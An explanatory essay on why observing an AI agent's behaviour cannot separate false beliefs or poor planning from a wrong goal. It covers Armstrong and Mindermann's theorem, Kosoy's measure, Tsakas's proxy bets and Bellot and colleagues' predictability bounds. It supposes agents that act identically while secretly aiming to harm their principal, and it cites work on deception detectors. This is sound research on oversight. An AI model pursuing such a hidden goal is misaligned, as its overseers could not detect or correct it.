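Suppose the purchasing agent now has true beliefs about all four suppliers but still buys from C, so the principal gets 40 instead of 100. Since the beliefs are right, the loss of 60 must come from the objective, the planner or both, but the agent's orders don't show which. An agent that wants C and plans perfectly places the same orders as one that has the principal's objective but always takes the third-best option. In the first case, the whole loss is goal divergence, because the same planner with the principal's objective would have picked A. In the second, it is all a capability shortfall, because the objective is already correct.

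Most people would dismiss the third-best explanation at once. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what could justify dismissing it in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person to infer their preferences, but their proofs don't depend on who is watching whom, so they apply equally to a principal watching an AI agent.

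### Any objective fits any behaviour

The proofs assume an observer who knows more than any real one could. She knows every state of the environment, every available action, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. She also knows the agent's policy $\pi$, so she can predict what it would do in every state, including states that never come up, and would learn nothing more by watching it for longer.

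She doesn't know the agent's reward function $R$, which represents its objective by giving each action in each state a value between −1 and 1. She also doesn't know its planner $p$, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that determines how the agent acts on its objective, including false beliefs. A pair $(p,R)$ is *compatible* with the policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

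Theorem 1 states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner returns $\pi$ when given that reward function. This is true because one planner returns $\pi$ for every reward function. Complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. It also rules out few planners, only those that never return $\pi$, whatever the reward function.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is the choice of units, which is harmless here because it doesn't change the preferences. The other is that many different rewards can explain one perfect choice, but an observer can narrow them down by watching a perfect planner in many environments. This doesn't work when the planner is unknown. Suppose the observer thinks the agent always picks its third-best option. If C leaves the market, the agent should then buy from D, the third-best of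 the three that remain. If it buys from B instead, the observer can still fit both choices with the odd explanation that the agent takes the third-best of four options and the second-best of three.

Armstrong and Mindermann also put the problem in terms of probability. How likely a policy is, given a reward function, depends on how likely each planner is:

$$P(\pi \mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi \mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

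The observer has to assume $P(p)$ because she can't infer it from the behaviour. This has been compared to David Hume's argument that no description of what is the case establishes what ought to be.

The ambiguity would matter less if all the compatible objectives recommended similar actions, but they don't. Suppose someone must choose a policy on behalf of an agent whose reward function could be anything in the permitted range. Let $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)$ be the regret of $\pi$, measured by $R$. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Tom Everitt and colleagues gives

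$$\max_{R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

so for any policy there is some reward function under which it does at least half as badly as the worst case possible. To see why, pick the $R$ with the widest gap $M$ between its best and worst policies. Under $R$, the chosen policy loses its distance from the top of that gap. Under $-R$ the order reverses, and it loses its distance from the bottom. The two losses add up to $M$, so at least one of them is $M/2$ or more. If two suppliers are worth 1 and −1 in an unknown order, the worst possible loss is 2, and nothing guarantees an expected loss below 1, which a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to an AI system that learns its principal's wishes by watching her and assumes nothing about how she plans.

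### Five explanations of one purchase

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three compatible pairs that exist for every policy, which they call degenerate. In the first, the planner is indifferent, so it produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the planner is greedy, so it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. In the third, the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

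The table applies these pairs to the purchase from C and adds two explanations in which the agent has a view about all the suppliers. As before, the goal and planner terms come from substituting the principal's objective.

| What the agent wants | What its planner does | Purchase with the principal's objective | Goal term | Planner term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Buys from C regardless | C | 0 | 60 |
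| To do whatever it does | Takes the best option | A | 60 | 0 |
| To avoid whatever it does | Takes the worst option | D | −40 | 100 |
| What the principal wants | Takes the third-best option | C | 0 | 60 |
| The opposite of what the principal wants | Takes the second-best option | B | 30 | 30 |

The last two rows are mirror images. For any compatible pair $(p,R)$, an observer can reverse the reward function and build a planner that reverses it back before using it, without changing the behaviour. So for every agent that tries to help its principal but does it badly, there is another that behaves identically while trying, just as badly, to harm her.

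### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that applying this preference to the problem in Theorem 1 doesn't pick out the right pair. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a full description of something.

Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, the reward function runs the policy's program and returns 1 if the proposed action matches the output and 0 otherwise. All three degenerate pairs are therefore within a few lines of the simplest compatible pair. Any pair and its mirror image are also about equally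 simple, since they differ by two minus signs.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the character 0 stands for one chosen pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching between two languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions they use never add more than $c$ bits, and they prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within $c$ bits of the minimum. They leave it to intuition how small $c$ should be, and what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. They call their simplicity results "semi-formal" because the proofs are exact once the language and $c$ are fixed, but the claim about languages people would actually call reasonable depends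 on judgement.

A gap of at most $c$ bits could still make one pair much more likely than another. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. But changing the language can shift lengths by as much as the gap itself, so which pair comes out more likely may depend on the language the observer chose.

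Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. An acceptable account of a person has to include the exact strength of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some participants given a puzzle about gambles changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. An acceptable explanation would therefore contain information about whoever is judging as well as about the agent.

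A critic can accept all this and still argue that the right pair might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. A table of a chess program's replies to every possible position would be enormous, but a short program can produce the same replies using a search procedure and a rule for scoring positions. The degenerate pairs would then be wrappers around that short program, each slightly longer than the right pair. The critic can add that the same argument against relying on simplicity would stop physicists from using it to separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions, which few people would accept.

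The objection seems right about the conjecture, which nobody has proved, but it helps a principal less than it appears to. The chess program has a short description as a planner and an objective because someone wrote it that way, and she doesn't know whether her trained network has such a description. The mirror-image pair also remains possible, and describing it takes only two extra minus signs.

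Other definitions of simplicity also fail to rule out all the wrong pairs. Penalising computing time seems to count against the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner needs no more time than the policy itself. Penalising only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and penalising only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it doesn't exclude an agent that is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

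### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who questioned Christiano's definition of alignment, has proposed a measure that uses complexity differently. It compares how much it takes to state a goal with how much it takes to match the agent's success at it. "Win at chess" takes a few lines to state, but a program that wins as often as a grandmaster takes far more code or computing. "Do whatever this agent does" takes as long to state as the agent's own program, so the measure gives it no credit.

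In her definition, a policy $\pi$ has goal-directed intelligence of at least $g$ if there is a utility function $U$ and a set of prior beliefs $\zeta$ such that every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$, judged by $U$ and $\zeta$, satisfies

$$C(\pi')\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0\,\|\,\zeta)+C(U)+g$$

Here $C$ increases with the length of a program and with the time and memory it uses. The middle term penalizes beliefs that depart from a standard starting point $\zeta_0$, which favours simple worlds. When $U$ is "do whatever $\pi$ does", $C(U)$ is about equal to $C(\pi)$, so $g$ is about zero.

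The measure can't identify a goal from a single purchase, because "buy from C" is as short as any goal that might explain it. But suppose the agent works through thousands of changing catalogues and nearly always finds the supplier with the highest survey score. If no simple rule does as well, $g$ could be high for survey scores, and the principal would have good reason to think the agent is pursuing them. The measure is therefore most useful for a capable agent with a wrong goal. When an agent fails because it plans badly, $g$ may be low for every goal, and then it doesn't show what the agent was trying to do.

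An agent can also score well on more than one goal. A buyer that found the third-best supplier in every catalogue would score highly on "find the third-best supplier", and perhaps also on the principal's own objective if no simple rule earned the principal as much. Kosoy conjectured that if a sufficiently intelligent agent scores well on two goals, the best policy for one must be nearly the best for the other. She later wrote that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might hold. She aims to produce behaviour that serves the unknown goal, which may be possible without identifying that goal exactly.

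The definition avoids the mirror-image problem by considering only how well an agent does at a goal and ignoring how consistently it fails. This choice is sensible, but it is an assumption about planners that observed behaviour cannot establish.

### Assuming that planners are rational, or nearly

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumption* for an assumption about the planner or the reward function that observation can't establish but that lets an observer choose among the planner-reward pairs compatible with the behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions beyond a taste for simplicity.

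If we assume that agents plan perfectly, we have to attribute every loss to goal divergence, because an agent that buys from C must want C. Researchers more often assume *noisy rationality*, in which an agent usually takes good options but sometimes takes worse ones at random, as the randomly erring planner with the $e^{u/10}$ rule does. With the principal's values of 100, 70, 40 and 0, that planner would buy from C about 0.24% of the time, and twice in a row about once in 180,000 pairs of orders. After two such orders, an observer who assumed this planner would reject the principal's objective as an explanation and conclude that the agent likes C. The observer would conclude the same if the agent bought from C because of a fixed weakness, such as never opening slow catalogues.

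Random noise can't explain a mistake that always goes in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. She may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. An observer who assumes her mistakes are only random noise can't tell this from the reverse, in which she overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

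*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a very mild mistake in the assumed link between wants and behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), inference that assumes perfect planning is not robust to any misspecification, while inference that assumes noisy rationality is robust to several kinds. Noisy rationality is therefore the better default for someone who must pick one, though it doesn't protect against the student's sort of error.

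A known bias can make goals easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with two rewards in view. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell which one she wants. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she prefers. An observer who knows she is an optimist learns what she wants, but one who assumes she plans rationally could badly misjudge it from the same steps.

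The default is harder to justify for AI agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn an agent's biases instead of having researchers guess them. They simulated agents moving around small grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, took long detours to avoid future temptations, overestimated the risk of slipping off course, or underestimated it. Each of these six types also had a noisy version, for twelve in all.

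The network had to learn how an agent turned rewards into movements, and then work backwards from its movements to the rewards. The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. That assumption isn't enough, because an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves the same as one that perfectly minimises its negative. So they tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the network was given the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 grids and had to infer the rest. In the other, it was given none, but started out imitating a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

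They scored each inferred reward function by planning perfectly for it and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned. They also checked how well each method predicted an agent's moves when the walls changed but the rewards didn't.

| Assumption about the agent | True reward earned, average over all twelve agents | Moves predicted correctly, perfect planner |
|---|---|---|
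| Plans perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Rewards known for 7,000 grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Starts near perfect, then adjusts | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| None beyond planning alike on similar grids | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row illustrates Theorem 1. The method that assumed least best predicted the agent's actions, even on unseen grids, but it learned almost nothing about the agent's objective. A principal who tests an explanation of her agent only by its predictions could choose that method and be badly wrong about the objective.

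The other rows show that learning a planner's biases can recover more reward than guessing them wrongly, but that the network's approximate planning loses some reward. When the researchers replaced the network with an exact model of near-perfect planning, they recovered 98.1% of the reward from perfect planners, against 86.9% for the network that had seen known rewards. When the perfect planners became noisy, the same model recovered only 8.7%. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that, with the networks of the time, the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Better networks should shrink that loss, but they would still need one of the additional assumptions.

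Both assumptions are harder to defend for an AI agent than for a person. When we watch a hungry person look for food, we have a good idea of what they want, so we can learn how they plan. A principal who tries to learn how her agent plans from tasks with a "known" goal must assume that it pursued that goal, which is close to what she wants to find out. She must also assume that it plans the same way when it buys supplies. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues call this second assumption strong even for people, who probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

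### Evidence beyond behaviour

The commenter under Mikulik's post who pointed to evidence beyond behaviour read the theorem fairly, because the theorem rules out only the naive way of dividing behaviour into ability and goals. A developer can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point, test it in situations nobody would put a person in, retrain it, and record every number inside it.

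Rerunning the model doesn't help, because Theorem 1 already allows the observer to know its whole policy. Retraining is not enough by itself either. Suppose the purchasing agent is trained on twenty examples of good purchases and buys from A from then on. It may have been able to find A all along but had a different goal, or the examples may have taught it to stop skipping the top two options. To choose between these explanations, the principal needs an assumption about how much an agent can learn from twenty examples.

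The theorem also applies to retraining tests if we define the policy to include what the agent would do after any further training, with the training data as one more input. A planner that ignores its reward function can produce this larger policy as easily as the original one. A retraining test therefore gives evidence about the agent's goals only if we assume something about how training changes goals and abilities. Such assumptions can be reasonable, and stating them makes them much easier to debate.

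Another commenter under Mikulik's post suggested measuring ability alone by inferring a reward function from the agent's behaviour in new conditions, training a fresh system until it does equally well by that reward, and counting the training steps. The count would show how hard it is to match the agent at whatever the inferred reward describes. But standard ways of inferring the reward assume that the agent plans perfectly or with random errors, and under either assumption the buyer that always takes the third-best option looks like an expert at finding third-best suppliers.

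Looking inside the agent can separate explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a full house that only two tens in his hand could beat. She calls his bet, either because she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or because she wants to charm him by losing and has taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. Two short programs for Alice both call the bet, and anyone who reads them can see which one estimates her chances from the cards and which from Bob's manner. Reading the programs works only if variables with names like "card estimate" do what their names suggest, and the parts of a trained network have no names.

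*Learning human preferences* generalises this point. Even someone who knows everything an agent does and its complete algorithm may not know which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. An observer could treat the beliefs and preferences as parts that only pass signals along, and label everything else as action selection. This labelling gives almost exactly the indifferent planner, and it is simpler than a sensible one because it needs fewer boundaries between parts.

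Further assumptions can rule out such labellings, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. In the comments, one reader asked whether preferences need to be a part of the algorithm at all, since onlookers might calculate them from several parts together. Even a part that researchers can label with confidence may not affect a given choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* points out that decoding information from a model's internal activations shows that the information is available there, but not that the model uses it to act.

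### Where the assumptions could come from

People judge one another well partly because they know what people are like. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that even for other animals, feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what drives them in most situations. Which drives to assume for language models, if any, is much less certain, and researchers disagree about it. An observer can also compare a person's words with their deeds, but a chatbot's statements are nearly all it does. The paper suggests that agents that write code or use software may make better subjects, since they have more chances to act against what they say.

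Mistaken assumptions about minds can survive a lot of evidence. A visitor from a species that is sincere only in public and under strong emotion would believe people's speeches and dismiss what they told her quietly in private, including any explanation of her mistake. A principal who assumes that a language model reveals its real aims when it reasons calmly at length might be making a similar mistake, which the model's own explanations couldn't correct.

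Assumptions can also rest on how a model was trained. A buyer that always takes the third-best option has to rank the suppliers correctly and then pass over the two best. If its developers rewarded it for good purchases, training should have removed that habit early, because the habit loses reward every time and is easy to drop. This is a good reason to reject the explanation that the agent bought from C because it always takes the third-best option, and it relies on how training works rather than on a comparison with people. It helps less in identifying the agent's goal because, as Christiano pointed out, a system's goal may differ from what its training rewarded.

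## Why behaviour cannot fully separate false beliefs from a wrong goal

If we assume an agent plans perfectly, we can rule out the buyer that always takes its third-best option, along with every other explanation that depends on a strange planner. The agent's behaviour is still ambiguous, because what it expects and what it wants jointly determine its choices, and we can observe only the combined effect.

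Suppose the café's agent can rent a stall for the weekend for $100. The stall brings in $300 if the town holds its festival and nothing if it doesn't, so the owner ends up $200 better off or $100 worse off. The true chance of a festival is 20%, so renting loses her $40 on average, but the agent rents the stall.

The agent may believe the chance of a festival is 0.5 and value money exactly as the owner does. It then expects a gain of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100 = 50. Or it may know that the true chance is 0.2 but, because its training rewarded busy days, value money 2.5 times as much as she does on festival days and only 0.625 times as much on other days. It then expects 0.2 × 2.5 × 200 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 100, which is also 50. The whole loss is a capability shortfall in the first case and goal divergence in the second.

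This works for any set of choices, because expected utility multiplies each probability by a utility. Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability the agent gives to state $s$, $u_s$ its utility function in that state, and $f_s$ what an option yields there. For any other probabilities $\tilde\mu$ that rule nothing out, we can define

$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \sum_s\tilde\mu(s)\,\tilde u_s(f_s)=\sum_s\mu(s)\,u_s(f_s)$$

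In the example, 0.5/0.2 is 2.5 and 0.5/0.8 is 0.625. The owner could offer the stall at every possible price and learn nothing more, because both versions of the agent would pay up to $150.

Countless other pairs fit. An agent with the owner's values would rent if it gave the festival more than a one-in-three chance. The $40 is therefore a capability shortfall if this agent's estimate is above one in three, and goal divergence if it is below.

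### Savage's assumption

The usual solution comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who assumed that utility is *state-independent*, meaning that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever state the world is in. Under this assumption, only the explanation with the 50% belief fits the agent's choices. Tsakas (2023) points out in *Belief identification by proxy* that ordinary choices can't test the assumption. An observer can check whether the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state, as the café's agent does when it prefers more money to less in any week. But passing such tests shows at most that some state-independent description fits the choices, and the true description may be different.

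Robert Aumann raised the problem in an exchange of letters with Savage. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives a version of the example they discussed. A man lies paralysed, and his wife privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. Under Savage's assumption that a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, this means she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovering. In fact she values money far more if he is well and they can spend it together. Her choice fits a belief of 10% if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers as when he doesn't.

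Paying her for accurate forecasts would not help. Under a standard scoring rule, which pays more the closer her stated probability is to what happens, she would do best, in her own judgment, by reporting 90%. Savage conceded that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along.

Some early theorists thought the problem harmless, because every pair of beliefs and goals that fits the behaviour predicts the same choices. Tsakas replies that people want to know beliefs for other reasons. The husband's employer might extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and would want the wife's honest opinion of that chance. The café owner has a similar reason to want to know the agent's beliefs, since a better festival forecast would stop the agent from renting the stall only if the agent had the odds wrong.

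State-independence seems doubtful for an AI agent that learned from grades. A purchasing agent that never pays for a backup supplier may think a breakdown is unlikely, or it may care very little about weeks so chaotic that nobody would grade its work.

### Betting on something the agent doesn't care about

Decision theorists have looked for weaker assumptions. Some ask what the agent would choose under stated probabilities. Others study how choices change as new information arrives, or study agents that can influence which state occurs. Tsakas adds a *proxy*, a second uncertain fact that the agent has no stake in once the state is fixed.

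For the café, the proxy could be a notice announcing the festival. The owner tells the agent that there is a 50% chance the notice is genuine, and that otherwise a prankster wrote it without knowing whether the festival would happen. She then offers bets on whether the notice is genuine. Some count only if the festival takes place, and others only if it doesn't. Within each group, all the money arrives in the same kind of week, so if the agent values money more in festival weeks, that scales every payoff equally and can't affect its choice.

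One agent gives the festival a 20% chance without the notice and an 80% chance if the notice is genuine. It will bet as if the notice is 80% likely to be genuine if there is a festival and 20% likely if there isn't. A second agent gives the festival a 50% chance without the notice and also 80% if the notice is genuine. It will bet at about 62% and 29%, so the bets distinguish the two agents.

The owner can also work backwards from the bets to the agent's belief before it saw any notice. For the agent that bets at 80% and 20%, the overall chance of a festival, $x$, must satisfy $0.8x+0.2(1-x)=0.5$, so $x$ is 0.5. The chance of both a festival and a fake notice is $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a fake gives the agent's earlier belief, 0.2.

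Tsakas proves that once an observer knows the agent's beliefs, ordinary choices also determine its utilities. Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to recovering both, but it still requires assumptions about the goal. The agent must accept the announced 50%, update by Bayes' rule (or in some other way the observer can calibrate), and not mind whether a prankster fooled it. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, which replace an awkward assumption with one that is easier to defend. The comparison seems fair, because assuming that an agent is indifferent to who wrote a notice is much weaker than assuming that it shares the owner's values.

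### Right in every test, unpredictable afterwards

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the observer much more to start with. The observer can measure an outcome $Y$, between 0 and 1, and knows that the agent's goal is to maximise its average. The agent's world model is a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and some unobserved factors. The equations also give what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value. Bellot and colleagues claim only that such equations describe how a network behaves, not that the network contains them.

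An agent is called *grounded* in an environment if it is right about the effects of each of its decisions there. In symbols, $P^{\widehat{M}_d}(V)=P^{M_d}(V)$ for every decision $d$, where $M$ is the real environment, $\widehat{M}$ is the agent's model of it and $V$ is the set of observed variables.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common kinds of patient, but the records don't show which kind each patient is. A blood-pressure variable $Z$ is 1 for two kinds and 0 for the others. The hospital wants to use the AI on patients who take a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for all of them. The table shows the outcomes under two models the AI might hold. T0 and T1 are the treatments, and outcomes are 1 if good and 0 if bad.

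| Patient | $Z$ before the drug | T0 before | T1 before | T0 with drug, model A | T1 with drug, model A | T0 with drug, model B | T1 with drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

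Both models fit all the observations. They differ only about patients 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with $Z$ at 1. With the drug, an AI that holds model A would choose treatment 1, and one that holds model B would choose treatment 0.

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* after a change if an observer can rule out at least one of its decisions. Their Theorem 1 covers changes that set some variables to a value $z$, when the agent sees context $c$. For each decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of cases under that decision with both the context $c$ and the value $z$, and let $m_d$ be the average of $Y$ in those cases. Let $r_d$ be the share of cases in which the variables had some value other than $z$, so that nobody saw what would have happened at $z$. A grounded agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are decisions $d$ and $d^{*}$ for which

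$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+r_d}-\frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}}>0$$

The left fraction is calculated as if every unobserved case turns out badly for $d$, and the right fraction as if every unobserved case turns out well for $d^{*}$. If $d$ still does better, the agent won't choose $d^{*}$, whichever permitted model it holds.

The medical AI sees no context, so the denominators equal 1 and the test simplifies to

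$$m_d\,q_d-\big(m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+r_{d^*}\big)>0$$

Before the drug, 40% of patients have $Z$ at 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The worst case for treatment 1 against treatment 0 is $0.4-(0.2+0.6)=-0.4$, and the worst case for treatment 0 against treatment 1 is $0.2-(0.4+0.6)=-0.8$. So in the AI's view, treatment 1 could be anything from 0.4 worse than treatment 0 to 0.8 better. Since this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. If 90% of patients had already had $Z$ at 1, and the treatments had worked for the same shares of them, the worst case for treatment 1 would have been $0.9-(0.45+0.1)=0.35$, and the observer could have ruled out treatment 0.

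Suppose model A is true and the AI gives treatment 0. Only 20% of patients do well instead of 80%, a value loss of 0.6. The AI may believe model B, in which case it made an honest mistake despite a perfect record of predictions. Or it may believe model A and have a goal that matched good health only until the drug arrived, in which case the loss comes from goal divergence.

Bellot and colleagues also relax the assumption that the observer knows the goal. If nothing links the AI's goal to $Y$, behaviour does not constrain its preferences after the change, and both worst cases fall to −1. If the AI's own measure of health is good at least 90% of the time when $Y$ is good, the worst cases are −0.64 and −0.82. Small errors in the AI's beliefs about the original environment have a similar effect, and in one calculation they moved the worst cases to −0.55 and −0.88. Watching an agent that is grounded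 in several environments narrows the range.

We also can't tell from behaviour how much harm an agent thinks it causes, which matters for Shah and colleagues' distinction between mistakes and misalignment. Choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 in the original population helps some patients and hurts others. Given the averages in the table, the AI could believe that this choice hurts nobody or that it hurts 40% of patients, and it would act the same either way.

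### Recovering the goal from known beliefs

Observers can do better if they choose the environments. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can decide what each action leads to and then watch an agent behave optimally. The agent gets a fixed reward for being in each of $d$ states. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round of pairings eliminates half the candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find where the agent is indifferent.

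Because a single environment can test all the states at once, the number of environments needed grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 1% of the range, about 27 environments are enough. They identify the reward function except for its units and an added constant. Amin and Singh set aside the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything and happens to act this way, because no experiment can rule it out.

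The method would rank D best and A worst for the purchasing agent that seeks survey scores. If D scores 10, C scores 8 and A scores 6, the agent would be indifferent between C and an even gamble on D and A. But the experimenter must know what odds the agent believes. If the agent distrusted her and believed the chance of D was only 50% when she announced 80%, she would conclude that it values C at 0.8 on a scale from 0 for A to 1 for D, when the correct value is 0.5.

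Few experimenters have such freedom. Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1 point each and the rest are worth nothing. They tried many single mazes with several settings of a standard method, and even the best combination misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. They therefore propose choosing each new maze according to how many of the remaining reward functions it would eliminate.

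Economists face the same problem when they infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) calculate that with 10 states and 4 actions, behaviour consists of 30 independent probabilities, while the rewards, beliefs and discount factor behind it come to 431 numbers. A common remedy is to assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If a principal dividing a loss among its causes makes this assumption, she sets the share due to false beliefs to zero before looking at any evidence, and so would attribute the café's $40 to a wrong goal.

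Even correct beliefs leave some freedom in the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that, with the beliefs and discount factor fixed, behaviour determines the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". The potential $h$ can be any function of the state, and the alternative rewards have the form

$$r_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}h(s')\,p(s'\mid s,a)-h(s)$$

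where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $p$ gives the agent's beliefs about what follows each action. A milk agent might, for example, earn a bonus on reaching a full fridge and pay it back on leaving that state. The extra terms cancel over time, so they don't affect its choices. But they cancel only under the beliefs $p$, and the same reward can produce different behaviour if the consequences of actions change. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments remove this freedom, leaving only an added constant.

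### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

Researchers can also assume a goal and infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumes the server wants only to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Given this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' choices of serve direction show how likely they think each direction is to lead to a win.

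Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a much more general result in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. An observer knows the agent's utility function and sees its policy under many interventions, each of which changes one or more variables in the environment. The agent knows which intervention is in force, and its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility. If the agent's regret is zero under every intervention, then for almost all such problems the observer can infer from its policies the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects the utility. If its regret is at most $\delta$ under every intervention, the observer can infer an approximation whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small.

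Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the idea behind the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose treatment F cures 60% of all patients, and treatment G works only on patients with a hidden condition. The observer varies the share of patients who have the condition and finds that the agent switches from F to G when the share passes 75%. The two treatments must look equally good to the agent at that point, so it thinks G cures 80% of patients with the condition, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

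The calculation depends on knowing what the agent wants. If it valued a cure by G only four-fifths as much as a cure by F, the same switch at 75% would mean it thinks G always works on those patients. Levine states that we can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions.

The theorem is also hard to use when investigating a large loss, because it applies to agents that do nearly as well as possible, measured by the known utility, under every intervention in the set. An agent that has just lost its principal a lot of money may not meet this condition. The theorem is therefore better suited to finding out what a successful agent knows than to diagnosing a failing one.

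| Result | What the observer needs, besides good planning | What behaviour then reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | The agent's beliefs about what its actions do | Its rewards, up to units and a constant |
| Richens and Everitt | Its utility function | An approximate causal model |
| Bellot and colleagues | Its utility function, and accurate beliefs in training | A range for its preferences after a change |
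| Tsakas | A fact with known odds in which it has no stake | Its beliefs, and from them its utilities |

### Whether work from 2026 closes the gap

Several papers from 2026 return to these questions, and none recovers both the goal and the beliefs from behaviour alone. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that when an agent isn't competent across the goals an observer tests, someone can construct a model that explains the agent's behaviour but differs from the true environment. A model extracted from a mediocre agent may therefore explain its choices while misdescribing the world, and the observer needs outside evidence to tell whether it does.

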